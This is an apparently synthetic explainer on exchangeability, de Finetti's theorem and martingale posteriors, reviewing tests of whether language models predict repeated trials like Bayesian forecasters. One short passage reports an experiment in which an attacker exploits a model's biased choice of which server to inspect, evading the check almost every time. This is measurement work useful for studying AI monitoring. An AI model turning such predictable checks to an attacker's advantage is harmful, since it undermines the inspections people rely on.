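# Whether language models predict repeated trials exchangeably, and how to elicit their uncertainty

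## What does it mean for predictions over repeated trials to be exchangeable?

Large language models assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. When the text records repeated trials, such as coin tosses or patients who received the same drug, these probabilities forecast the next trial. If the order of the trials carries no information, the forecasts should be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same outcomes gets the same probability. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a forecaster whose predictions are exchangeable over an unlimited run of trials predicts as if every trial had the same fixed but unknown chance of success. The forecasts also determine how uncertain the forecaster is about that chance.

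If a language model predicts exchangeably, researchers can work out its uncertainty from its predictions, without asking how sure it is. Otherwise, they have to rely more on other methods, such as asking the model to state a probability, repeating the question many times, or correcting its probabilities against past results.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives an example of why exchangeability matters. A drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a headache trial. It uses a language model to fill in the other 50 and decides on that basis whether to stop the trial early. The trial is designed so that the order of the patients has no effect. But if the forecast changes when the company fills in patient 100 before patient 51, the company has no reason to prefer one forecast over the other.

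### From the next token to a whole sequence

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the next outcome, given everything earlier in its context (the text it is working from). Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the sequence as a whole. For three outcomes,

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given". The rule holds for any predictor and assumes nothing about how the model works. The model's weights, the numbers that training set, stay fixed throughout. Its predictions change only because the context grows, and researchers call this adjustment in-context learning.

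Some probability always goes to tokens that are not outcomes, so researchers rescale the probabilities of the permitted outcomes to add up to one. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* after asking models for a digit drawn uniformly from 0 to 9. OLMo3-7B-Think, a small open model trained to reason step by step, put 69% on the digit 3. Its base model, which lacks that training, put between 5.7% and 13.6% on each digit. The researchers had to switch off the reasoning to get these figures, because once a model has written out its reasoning, the text may already contain the answer, and the token probabilities after that point no longer describe the original choice.

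### Exchangeability and independence

A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if, for every number of trials n and every reordering σ of the positions 1 to n,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)).

Independence is a stronger condition, under which no outcome changes the probability of any other. Independent trials with the same distribution are always exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Exchangeable trials need not be independent, as *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) illustrates with a mixture of two possible biases. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and someone picks one at random and tosses only that coin. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5. After one head it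 is 0.82, since the head is evidence for the coin that favors heads. The tosses are therefore dependent, but they are still exchangeable because reordering a sequence of results does not change its probability.

The standard example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). The probability that the next toss is heads is then

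(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace this rule of succession to Laplace in 1774. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two heads. The sequence HHT therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. HTH and THH each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12.

A forecaster who expects alternation might assign probability 0.5 to each side on the first toss, and 0.8 on each later toss to the side that did not come up last.

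| Sequence | Coin known to be fair | Coin of unknown bias, uniform prior | Alternation expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | 1/8 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| HTH | 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| THH | 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 |

The forecaster who expects alternation makes HTH four times as likely as HHT. This breaks no rule of probability, and it is the better forecast for a process that does tend to alternate. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) stresses, exchangeability is primarily an assumption about the data, and it is sometimes wrong. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives two cases where it is wrong, when someone chooses each new input based on earlier results and when the process drifts during data collection. A fair test of a language model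 therefore needs trials whose order carries no information, and a prompt that makes this clear.

Exchangeable predictions can come from many different priors. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives a more general formula than Laplace's rule. Its forecast for heads is (a + heads) / (a + b + tosses), where a and b act like counts of heads and tails seen before the first toss. Setting a = b = 1 gives Laplace's rule, which forecasts 0.8 after three heads in a row, while a = b = 10 gives 0.57. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving prior probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. After ten heads, his rule gives 0.993 for another, compared with 0.917 under Laplace's. All of these rules are exchangeable, so a model that departs from Laplace's rule can still pass a test of exchangeability.

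An exchangeable forecaster's next prediction can depend only on how many times each outcome has occurred so far, so if shuffling the earlier outcomes changes the prediction, the forecaster isn't exchangeable. A forecaster can pass this check and still not be exchangeable. For example, a forecaster might give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, 0.9 after one head and 0.4 after one tail. Shuffling can't change its second prediction, because there is only one earlier outcome, but it gives HT a probability of 0.05 and TH a probability of 0.20, while an exchangeable forecaster would give both the same probability.

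### What de Finetti's theorem licenses

In the coin example the calculation starts from an unknown bias and arrives at equal probabilities for every ordering. De Finetti's theorem goes in the opposite direction. If an endless sequence of two-valued outcomes is exchangeable, its probabilities must be a weighted average of the probabilities from independent tosses of coins with different biases, and only one set of weights will do. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, write it as follows, here for a sequence with h heads in n tosses:

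P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θʰ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(θ)

Here θ is a possible bias of the coin, and θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ is the probability of the sequence given that bias. The weights μ act as a prior over θ. If μ is uniform, the probability of two heads and a tail, in a given order, is ∫₀¹θ²(1 − θ)dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, as before. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, the share of heads in an exchangeable sequence converges to a limit with probability one, and μ is the forecaster's distribution for that limit, so θ need not be treated as a physical property of the coin.

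Forecasters who put different weights on the possible rates can make the same prediction for the next trial, but their joint predictions for several trials can reveal the difference. Polson and Zantedeschi compare two forecasters who both put the chance that a component fails at 0.1. One is certain that the failure rate is 0.1, and so gives four failures out of four a probability of 1 in 10,000. The other thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, and gives the same event a probability of about 6.5 in 10,000.

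De Finetti's theorem holds only approximately for finite sequences. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) repeats a counterexample from the statistician Persi Diaconis in which a sequence of two outcomes is either HT or TH, with probability 1/2 each. The pair is exchangeable, but no mixture of coins can produce it, because every coin in the mixture would have to always land tails to rule out HH and always land heads to rule out TT. Drawing both balls from an urn with one red and one black ball gives the same pattern, and the sequence stops there because the urn is empty.

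Diaconis and David Freedman showed how the problem shrinks as the sequence gets longer. For an exchangeable sequence of n two-valued outcomes, some mixture of coins matches the distribution of the first k to within 4k/n, on a distance scale from 0 to 2. For the first 10 tosses of 1,000, the bound is 0.04, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.02. For the first 10 of 20, the bound is 2, which allows any discrepancy.

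A language model's context is finite, so only the approximate version of de Finetti's theorem applies. If a few dozen outcomes are exchangeable, it is reasonable to treat the first few as if they came from a process with a hidden bias, but much less reasonable to treat the whole run that way. The design of language models doesn't guarantee exchangeability even over a few dozen outcomes. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that process each token together with its position. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that a transformer's predictions can therefore vary with the order of the same examples. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls a transformer "in-context exchangeable" only if its own distribution over sequences is exchangeable, and applies de Finetti's theorem only to such transformers. Experiments are needed to determine whether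 a particular model meets this condition, and how nearly.

### Three things that go by the name of repeated trials

"Repeated trials" can mean three things in experiments on language models. A researcher may list outcomes in the prompt and read the model's probabilities. The model may simulate outcomes one after another in a single context, with each outcome depending on the earlier ones. Or the researcher may send the same prompt in many separate calls and collect the answers.

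Researchers can test exchangeability most directly with listed outcomes, by choosing a sequence, multiplying the model's probabilities along it, and comparing the result with those for other orderings. Simulated outcomes follow the same conditional probabilities if the wording around them is the same and the program samples from the model's probabilities unaltered. Many systems instead apply a temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, and this alone can destroy exchangeability. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, a model that follows Laplace's rule exactly would produce HHT with probability 0.04 but HTH with probability 0.05.

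Exchangeable predictions also have the weaker martingale property, which means that simulating further trials leaves the prediction unchanged on average. In an exchangeable sequence, the correlation between two trials cannot depend on how far apart they are. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw digits one at a time, with all its earlier draws in the prompt, and found a weak negative correlation between draws up to about ten steps apart. A negative correlation only at short distances suggests some dependence on order, though this result comes from one model on one task.

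Answers from separate calls, by contrast, are always exchangeable if the model, prompt and sampling settings are fixed and no memory passes between calls. Each answer is then an independent draw from one distribution Q, so the probability of a sequence of answers is Q(a₁) × Q(a₂) × … × Q(aₙ), which is the same in any order. This holds for every model, and even for the forecaster who expects alternation, because a forecaster asked afresh each time for a first toss has no earlier toss to alternate from. Only listed and simulated outcomes can therefore test whether a model predicts exchangeably.

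Exchangeable predictions can still be badly wrong. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate calls asking a model to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who knew how often the model chose each server and targeted the least inspected one would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, depending on which of three Gemini models made the choice. If the choice were uniform, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time.

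Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for samples from 15 standard distributions, either 1,000 in one response or one in each of 1,000 separate calls. With separate calls, 10 of the 11 models matched none of the distributions, while with a single response the median model matched 7% of them. The poor result for separate calls shows that the models failed to match the distribution in the prompt, which has no bearing on exchangeability.

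### Kinds of uncertainty and measures of a forecast

Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would reduce, such as not knowing a coin's bias. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when the process is fully known. With a uniform prior and no tosses yet, the variance of the next toss (counting heads as 1 and tails as 0) is 1/4, of which 1/12 is epistemic and 1/6 aleatoric. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the predicted probability of heads is still 1/2 and the total variance is still 1/4, but the epistemic part has fallen to about 0.002.

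Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives rain 0.7 and no rain 0.4 is incoherent because the two add up to 1.1, and is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss. Calibration is agreement with observed frequencies, so about 70 of 100 events forecast at 0.7 should occur. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, stresses the difference: coherence concerns only how the forecaster's probabilities fit together, while calibration also depends on the process that produces the outcomes. The forecaster who expects alternation is coherent but miscalibrated on a fair coin, repeatedly giving 0.8 to events that happen half the time.

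Expected calibration error measures such gaps. It groups forecasts of similar size, takes the absolute difference between each group's average forecast and observed frequency, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 forecasts of 0.9 come true 80% of the time and 40 forecasts of 0.6 come true 65% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends on the grouping, and a forecaster can reduce it to zero by always predicting the overall frequency, even though those forecasts don't distinguish one case from another.

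The Brier score and log loss both compare a forecast with its outcome, and lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. If the event happens, log loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

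Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a Brier score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and a worse 0.25 from reporting 0.9. These scores also measure how informative forecasts are, which calibration alone does not. On a record that alternates strictly between heads and tails, Laplace's rule stays close to 1/2 and is very nearly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.25 per toss. The forecaster who expects alternation is underconfident but gets a better score, 0.04 per toss from the second toss on.

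The log losses along a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of its joint probability, so an exchangeable forecaster has the same total loss for every ordering of the same outcomes. Under Laplace's rule, the total for two heads and a tail is 2.48 in any order, while the forecaster who expects alternation has a total of 1.14 for HTH and 2.53 for HHT. A low total does not prove exchangeability, however. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* notes that a model's cumulative loss can stay close to that of an exact Bayesian forecaster even when exact exchangeability fails.

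## How can a sequence of predictions reveal what a predictor does not know?

Suppose two forecasters both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss of a coin. One is certain that the coin is fair. The other knows nothing about its bias and starts from a uniform prior, which leads to Laplace's rule. Only the second has any epistemic uncertainty, and because of it they give different probabilities to the joint outcomes of two tosses.

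| First two tosses | Certain the coin is fair | Uniform prior on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| HT | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| TH | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| TT | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

The difference shows up in the covariance between the tosses, which measures how far they tend to come out alike. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, it is the probability of two heads minus the product of the separate probabilities of heads. That gives 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for the first forecaster and 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 for the second. The variance of the uniform prior is also 1/12, and the match is no accident. If the bias is θ, two heads have probability θ², so averaging over the possible biases gives

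Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[θ²] − E[θ]² = Var(θ).

The covariance also equals the probability of heads multiplied by the rise in that probability after one head, here 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2). For someone who already knows the bias, the rise is zero because a toss teaches them nothing about it. The rise also shrinks as data accumulate. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, another head moves Laplace's forecast only from 0.500 to 0.505, and the covariance is about 0.0024. Multiplying a model's probabilities gives a covariance this small directly, but estimating it from sampled pairs of tosses would take tens of thousands of pairs.

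*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about image classifiers. A conventional network may split its probability evenly between two labels because the image is ambiguous or because it has had too little training data, and its prediction for that one image doesn't show which. According to *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), this is why Ian Osband and colleagues argued for judging such systems by their joint predictions over several inputs.

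Two tosses reveal only the variance of the unknown bias θ. Polson and Zantedeschi show that a forecast for k tosses depends on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ, and that the probabilities of unbroken runs of every length together determine the whole distribution of θ. A long simulated sequence can therefore reveal much more about θ than a pair of tosses can.

### The martingale property

Let pₙ be the probability of heads on the next toss after n outcomes. Suppose the forecaster simulates that toss, drawing heads with probability pₙ, and updates on the result. The martingale property requires the updated prediction to equal pₙ on average:

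pₙ × (prediction after another head) + (1 − pₙ) × (prediction after another tail) = pₙ.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. Predictions made with Laplace's rule have this property. After one head, the predicted probability of heads is 2/3. If the next toss is simulated from that prediction, the probability becomes 3/4 after a head or 1/2 after a tail, so its average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

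The property follows from exchangeability. After any n outcomes, swapping trials n + 1 and n + 2 leaves all joint probabilities unchanged, so heads must be equally likely on both. The probability of heads on trial n + 1 is pₙ. Summing over the two possible outcomes of trial n + 1 gives the probability of heads on trial n + 2, which is the left-hand side of the equation. The same swap works for any later trial, so given the data so far, every future trial has the same probability of heads. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, call such sequences conditionally identically distributed. With more than two possible outcomes, the equation must hold for the probability of each one.

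The property must hold after every possible history, including simulated ones. The forecaster who expects alternation gives heads a probability of 0.2 after one head. After one more simulated toss, the forecaster's average prediction for heads is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the property fails. Before the first toss, the same forecaster's average prediction for every later toss is 0.5, because heads and tails play symmetrical roles, so tracking only that average would not reveal the failure. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a stable average as necessary for the property but not sufficient.

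Falck and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that simulated outcomes contain no new information about the world. If a model's average prediction changes when it is given its own simulations, it is treating its output as evidence. They call this an "introspective hallucination".

### The martingale posterior

Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so the variance of the prediction after many simulated tosses is the sum of the average squared changes. A number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, so the average squared changes must approach zero. Under Laplace's rule, the first simulated toss contributes 1/36 to the variance and the second 1/72, and the total approaches 1/12. Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s that a martingale confined to a fixed range also converges with probability one, so the predictions in each simulated run approach a limit. The limit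 differs from run to run, but its average is the prediction at the start.

If the predictions are exchangeable, the limit corresponds to the coin's unknown bias, and its distribution across runs is the Bayesian posterior, which is the forecaster's distribution for the bias after seeing the data. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, illustrate this with ten measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for the mean centered on 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. They simulated 1,000 further measurements in each of many runs, updating the estimate of the mean after each measurement. The distribution of the final estimates almost exactly matched the posterior.

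They conclude that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations. Anyone who had seen every toss the coin would ever make would know its bias, so uncertainty about the bias amounts to uncertainty about the tosses not yet seen. On this view a forecaster needs no explicit prior, only a rule for predicting the next observation that satisfies the martingale property. Fong and colleagues call the distribution of the long-run result the martingale posterior, and the procedure for drawing from it predictive resampling:

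1. Start with the observed outcomes and compute the predictive distribution for the next one.
2. Draw an outcome from that distribution.
3. Add the outcome to the data and compute the new predictive distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prediction has almost stopped moving, or until a finite population is complete.
5. Record the final prediction, or the quantity of interest computed from the observed and simulated outcomes together.
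6. Return to the original data and repeat the whole procedure many times. The spread of the recorded values approximates the martingale posterior.

Every run ends at 1/2 for the forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair. The forecaster with a uniform prior produces runs that end anywhere between 0 and 1, about a quarter of them below 0.25.

Without step 3, every draw would come from the same distribution, and the share of heads in a long run would approach the initial prediction whatever the forecaster knew about the coin. Fong and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the standard bootstrap, which resamples a data set without updating between draws. Each simulated outcome therefore has to be in a language model's context before the model produces the next one.

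The runs also have to be long compared with the data. With a uniform prior, n observed tosses and m simulated ones, the variance of the final predictions across runs is only m / (n + 2 + m) of the full posterior variance. After 100 observed tosses, simulating 50 more recovers 33% of the posterior variance and simulating 1,000 recovers 91%. The share of heads among the simulated tosses alone has too much variance, because it includes the sampling error of a short run. With 50 simulated tosses, its variance is about three times the posterior variance. Falck and colleagues, who use short runs, allow for this by comparing the model with a Bayesian forecaster over runs of the same length.

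When the population is finite, stopping the predictions at its last member gives the exact answer. Suppose 30 of the first 50 patients in the headache trial were free of symptoms, and the company uses Laplace's rule to predict the other 50. The standard deviation of the symptom-free share among all 100 is about 0.048. The standard deviation of the drug's long-run success rate is larger, about 0.067, because that rate would still be uncertain after the trial.

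*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists extensions of the method to time series, quantile regression and mixture models. The result always depends on the prediction rule. The simplest rule uses the observed frequencies as the forecast, and Fong and colleagues show that predictive resampling then reproduces the Bayesian bootstrap. After three heads and a tail, this rule gives heads probability 3/4, and the martingale posterior leaves considerable uncertainty about the coin's bias. But after three heads and no tails, the rule gives heads probability 1, so every simulated toss is heads and the martingale posterior shows no uncertainty.

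### A forecaster who passes without being exchangeable

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but the reverse does not hold. Consider a forecaster who starts at 1/2 and moves halfway towards each outcome, so that a head takes a prediction p to (p + 1)/2 and a tail takes it to p/2. The average after a simulated toss is

p × (p + 1)/2 + (1 − p) × p/2 = p,

so the property holds after every history. The order of the outcomes still matters:

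| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| HHT | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.125 ≈ 0.047 |
| HTH | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.375 ≈ 0.047 |
| THH | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.625 ≈ 0.078 |

HHT and HTH are equally likely because, with two possible outcomes, the martingale property guarantees that swapping the last two trials leaves a sequence's probability unchanged. It does not guarantee this for swaps of earlier trials. This forecaster gives recent outcomes more weight, so it predicts heads with probability 0.625 after TH and 0.375 after HT.

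This forecaster would fail a check that shuffles the earlier outcomes and compares the next predictions. The forecaster who gives heads 0.5 at first, then 0.9 after a head or 0.4 after a tail, passes the shuffling check but fails the martingale check, because the average prediction after one simulated toss is 0.65 rather than 0.5. For two-valued outcomes, a forecaster who passes both checks after every history is exchangeable. The martingale property ensures that swapping the outcomes of two neighboring trials does not change their joint probability. Insensitivity to shuffling keeps all later predictions the same after the swap, and repeated neighboring swaps can produce any reordering.

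An urn can illustrate both rules. In George Pólya's scheme, someone draws a ball, notes its color and returns it with a fixed number of extra balls of that color. Starting with one white and one red ball and adding one extra ball each time gives Laplace's rule. Berti and colleagues study urns in which the number of added balls varies from draw to draw. These keep the martingale property but in general lose exchangeability. The forecaster who moves halfway corresponds to an urn whose contents double at every draw with balls of the drawn color, so the latest draw counts for as much as everything before it.

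Berti and colleagues prove that every sequence with the martingale property is asymptotically exchangeable. As the sequence goes on, the remaining trials behave more and more like an exchangeable sequence and, given the past, like independent draws with a fixed probability. The share of heads converges to the same limit as the predictions. But the theorem gives no number of trials after which the approximation is good, so it offers little assurance about the first few dozen outcomes in a language model's context.

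In the halfway example, the prediction can settle only by approaching 0 or 1, so half the runs end in unbroken heads and half in unbroken tails. The martingale posterior therefore describes a coin that always lands the same way. This is correct for the long run, but it implies a probability of 1/2 for heads on both of the first two tosses, while the forecaster gives 3/8. The covariance is also misleading, since it is 0.125 between the first two tosses, half the variance of the limit, and 0.156 between the second and third.

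### What a failed or passed test permits one to infer

If the predictions clearly violate this property, they are not exchangeable, and no prior over a fixed bias can reproduce them. This holds for finite sequences too, because exchangeability over a finite number of trials requires the property within those trials. Predictive resampling also loses its justification, because the runs may not settle, and if they do, their average may differ from the initial forecast. The forecasts may still be good if the order of the trials matters.

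Falck and colleagues also work out how large a failure is tolerable. The error in the average prediction need only be small, but the error in the covariance must be small compared with 1/n, because the posterior variance shrinks at that rate. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, an error of 0.001 in the covariance would change the estimated epistemic variance by about 40%.

A model is more likely to depart from the pattern at least once in a longer run. If the chance is 1% at each step, it is 63% over 100 steps. But predictive resampling needs long runs to recover the full spread of the model's uncertainty, so a model may satisfy the property only over runs that are too short for this.

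Passing the martingale test supports a weaker conclusion than failing it. A pass is consistent with exchangeability but does not establish it, and it applies only to the histories and run lengths tested. It also does not show how uncertain the forecaster is. A forecaster certain that the coin is fair, one with a uniform prior and one who moves halfway toward each outcome all satisfy the martingale condition and start at 1/2, but they give two heads in a row probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8. Polson and Zantedeschi stress that the condition fixes the mean of the limiting prediction but not its spread. For a language model, the spread has to be found by multiplying its probabilities along sequences or by resampling. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that the martingale posterior is the standard Bayesian posterior if the predictions are also exchangeable.

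Even then, the result describes the forecaster's own uncertainty, which may be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss, whatever the earlier outcomes. These predictions are exchangeable and pass every martingale test. Every run of predictive resampling ends at 0.9, which indicates no epistemic uncertainty, even if the coin is fair.

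## Do a model's simulated trials pass the martingale test?

Falck and colleagues first applied the martingale test to language models in 2024. They tested six models: two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2-7B, and Mistral-7B. Most passed on short runs of simulated coin tosses, but the models failed more often on longer runs and on other kinds of data. Far more capable models have since replaced all six.

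### The headache trial in detail

In the headache trial, half of the 100 patients take the new drug and half take ibuprofen, and the company records whether each is free of symptoms four hours later. The company uses the model to complete the trial many times, each time filling in patients 51 to 100 by predictive resampling. If the new drug beats ibuprofen by more than a set margin on average across the completed trials, the company continues the real trial.

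Under the martingale property, the average result should match what the model predicts directly from the 50 real patients. If the model's predictions rise as it reads its own simulated patients, the completed trials will look better than the real results justify. If the model simulates half of the patients on the new drug and this drift raises their recovery rate by 0.1, the rate for the whole group rises by 0.05. An equal drift among the ibuprofen patients would cancel this out when the two groups are compared, but the two drifts may not be equal.

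The company may also want to know how to reduce its uncertainty. Waiting for the other 50 patients would reduce the epistemic part, and recording more about each patient, such as a genetic predisposition, might reduce the aleatoric part. Falck and colleagues argue that a model without the martingale property offers no principled way to separate the two parts.

### Three statistics

In each test, the prompt contains n real outcomes and the model simulates m more, one at a time. The researchers usually generated 200 of these runs, called paths, for each setting.

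The first statistic measures how the mean changes along a path by taking the average of the first half of the simulated outcomes minus the average of the second half. If a path of ten tosses, with heads as 1, runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the first half averages 0.4 and the second 0.8, so the difference is −0.4. A single path can easily produce such a gap by chance. But under the martingale property every simulated outcome has the same expected value, so the average difference over many paths should be close to zero. For measurements that are not just 0 or 1, the researchers also compared the squares of the outcomes, which can reveal a change in spread.

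The second statistic measures how the correlation between outcomes changes with the distance between them. For a gap of k trials it averages

(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ

over all positions i and all paths, where zᵢ is the i-th simulated outcome. For coin tosses the product is zero unless toss i is heads. The statistic therefore compares how often heads follows heads on the very next toss with how often it does so k tosses later. The two frequencies should be equal, because once toss i is known, the martingale property gives every later toss the same probability of heads.

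The first statistic would not detect the forecaster who expects alternation, because that forecaster's average prediction hardly changes along a path. But this forecaster produces heads on two neighboring tosses with probability 0.10 and on two tosses two places apart with probability 0.34, so the second statistic is about −0.24 for k = 2 and the forecaster clearly fails the test.

The third statistic measures epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as the prompt contains more real data. For each path, the researchers fitted the parameter that best explained the simulated outcomes, which for coin tosses is the share of heads. They then checked how the interquartile range of the fitted values across paths (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) changed with n.

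For a Bayesian forecaster, the spread of the fitted values falls roughly as 1/√n if the length of the simulated paths grows in proportion to n. Suppose a coin has landed heads half the time, and a forecaster using Laplace's rule simulates half as many tosses as it has seen. The standard deviation of the fitted values is about 0.19 after 20 real tosses and 0.086 after 100, so five times as much data cuts the spread by slightly more than half.

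### The comparison with a reference forecaster

Even a perfect Bayesian forecaster would not score exactly zero on the first two statistics, since the paths are random. To measure how much deviation chance alone can produce, Falck and colleagues built a reference model that follows Bayes' rule exactly, using Laplace's rule for coin tosses. They drew 300 sets of paths from this model, computed the statistics for each set, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the values. A language model failed a check if its value fell outside this range. A perfect Bayesian forecaster would also fail about one check in 20, so a single failure is weak evidence that a language model departs from Bayes' rule.

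A language model is unlikely to fail on the first two statistics only because its prior differs from the reference model's. Their expected value is zero under every prior, and the prior affects only the width of the range. With 50 real tosses in the prompt, it hardly affects even that. In one setting, the researchers replaced the uniform prior with one whose mean probability of heads is 1 in 12, and the limits of the range moved by about 0.0001.

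The researchers took several steps to make the test fair. They told the model in the prompt that the outcomes were independent and identically distributed, with an unknown probability. They shuffled the real outcomes before each path so that the results would not depend on a single ordering. They also discarded paths with extreme averages, which makes the checks more lenient toward a model that occasionally produces such a path.

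Real and simulated outcomes must also look the same to the model, which might otherwise treat them differently. This was easy with models that simply continue a text. But GPT-4 was available only through a chat interface that marks who wrote what, so the researchers called it once for every simulated outcome and added each result to the user's side of the conversation. This was expensive, so they ran fewer tests on GPT-4.

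| Test | True process | Real outcomes in the prompt | Simulated outcomes per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 20, 50 or 100 | Half or twice as many |
| Normal draws | Mean of −1, 0 or 1, variance of 1 | 20, 50 or 100 | Half or twice as many |
| Patient records | Disease with probability 0.7 given a fever, 0.3 without | 80 (100 in the appendix) | 40 (50 in the appendix) |

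### Coin tosses

With 50 real tosses and paths of 25, most models stayed within the reference ranges. The main exception was GPT-4, which fell outside them when the true probability of heads was 0.3 or 0.5. The models left the ranges more often on paths of 100. Results were much the same with 20 or 100 real tosses in the prompt. The smaller GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, did badly even on short paths, which shows that the task requires some ability to learn from examples. Replacing 1 and 0 with "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference.

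The test is also more sensitive on longer paths. With 200 paths and a coin that has landed heads half the time, the first statistic for an exact Bayesian forecaster would fall within about 0.028 of zero in 95% of experiments on paths of 25 flips, and within about 0.014 on paths of 100. If the two halves of a model's paths differed by 0.02, the model would usually pass on the short paths and fail on the long ones. Some of the extra failures on long paths may reflect the test's greater sensitivity rather than worse behavior.

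On paths of 100, chance alone moves the second statistic by up to about 0.005 in either direction, which is about as large as the variance of Laplace's posterior after 25 heads in 50 tosses. A model can therefore pass this check even when its covariances are too inaccurate to give a usable estimate of its epistemic uncertainty.

Falck and colleagues also had Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B simulate paths of 1,000 tosses after 100 real ones. The deviations became more severe, and the first statistic was consistently large and negative. On average, the second half of each path contained more ones than the first half, so the models drifted steadily toward 1 with no new evidence for it.

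The finding matters to social scientists who use language models to stand in for survey participants. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) points out that, before any participants have been simulated, the forecast for the 200th should be the same as for the 20th. The paper describes Falck and colleagues' result as a consistent drift in GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, especially on longer sequences. That description overstates the coin-toss results, where most models passed on short paths, but simulating 200 participants requires a long path.

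### Normal draws and patient records

The second test used numbers drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean and a variance of 1, written to one decimal place. These are harder to predict than coin tosses because a number such as −1.3 takes several tokens, and the model must get the combination right. When the true mean was −1 and the models were given 100 real draws before simulating paths of 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from the reference. When the true mean was 0, the models often appeared to pass on short paths.

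GPT-3.5 passed the test and its average stayed stable, but its draws varied too little for a good Bayesian forecaster. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a forecaster who is also unsure of the mean should produce draws with a variance slightly above 1. GPT-3.5's draws had a variance of 0.711 (95% confidence interval 0.680 to 0.742), and no prior over the mean can produce a variance that low.

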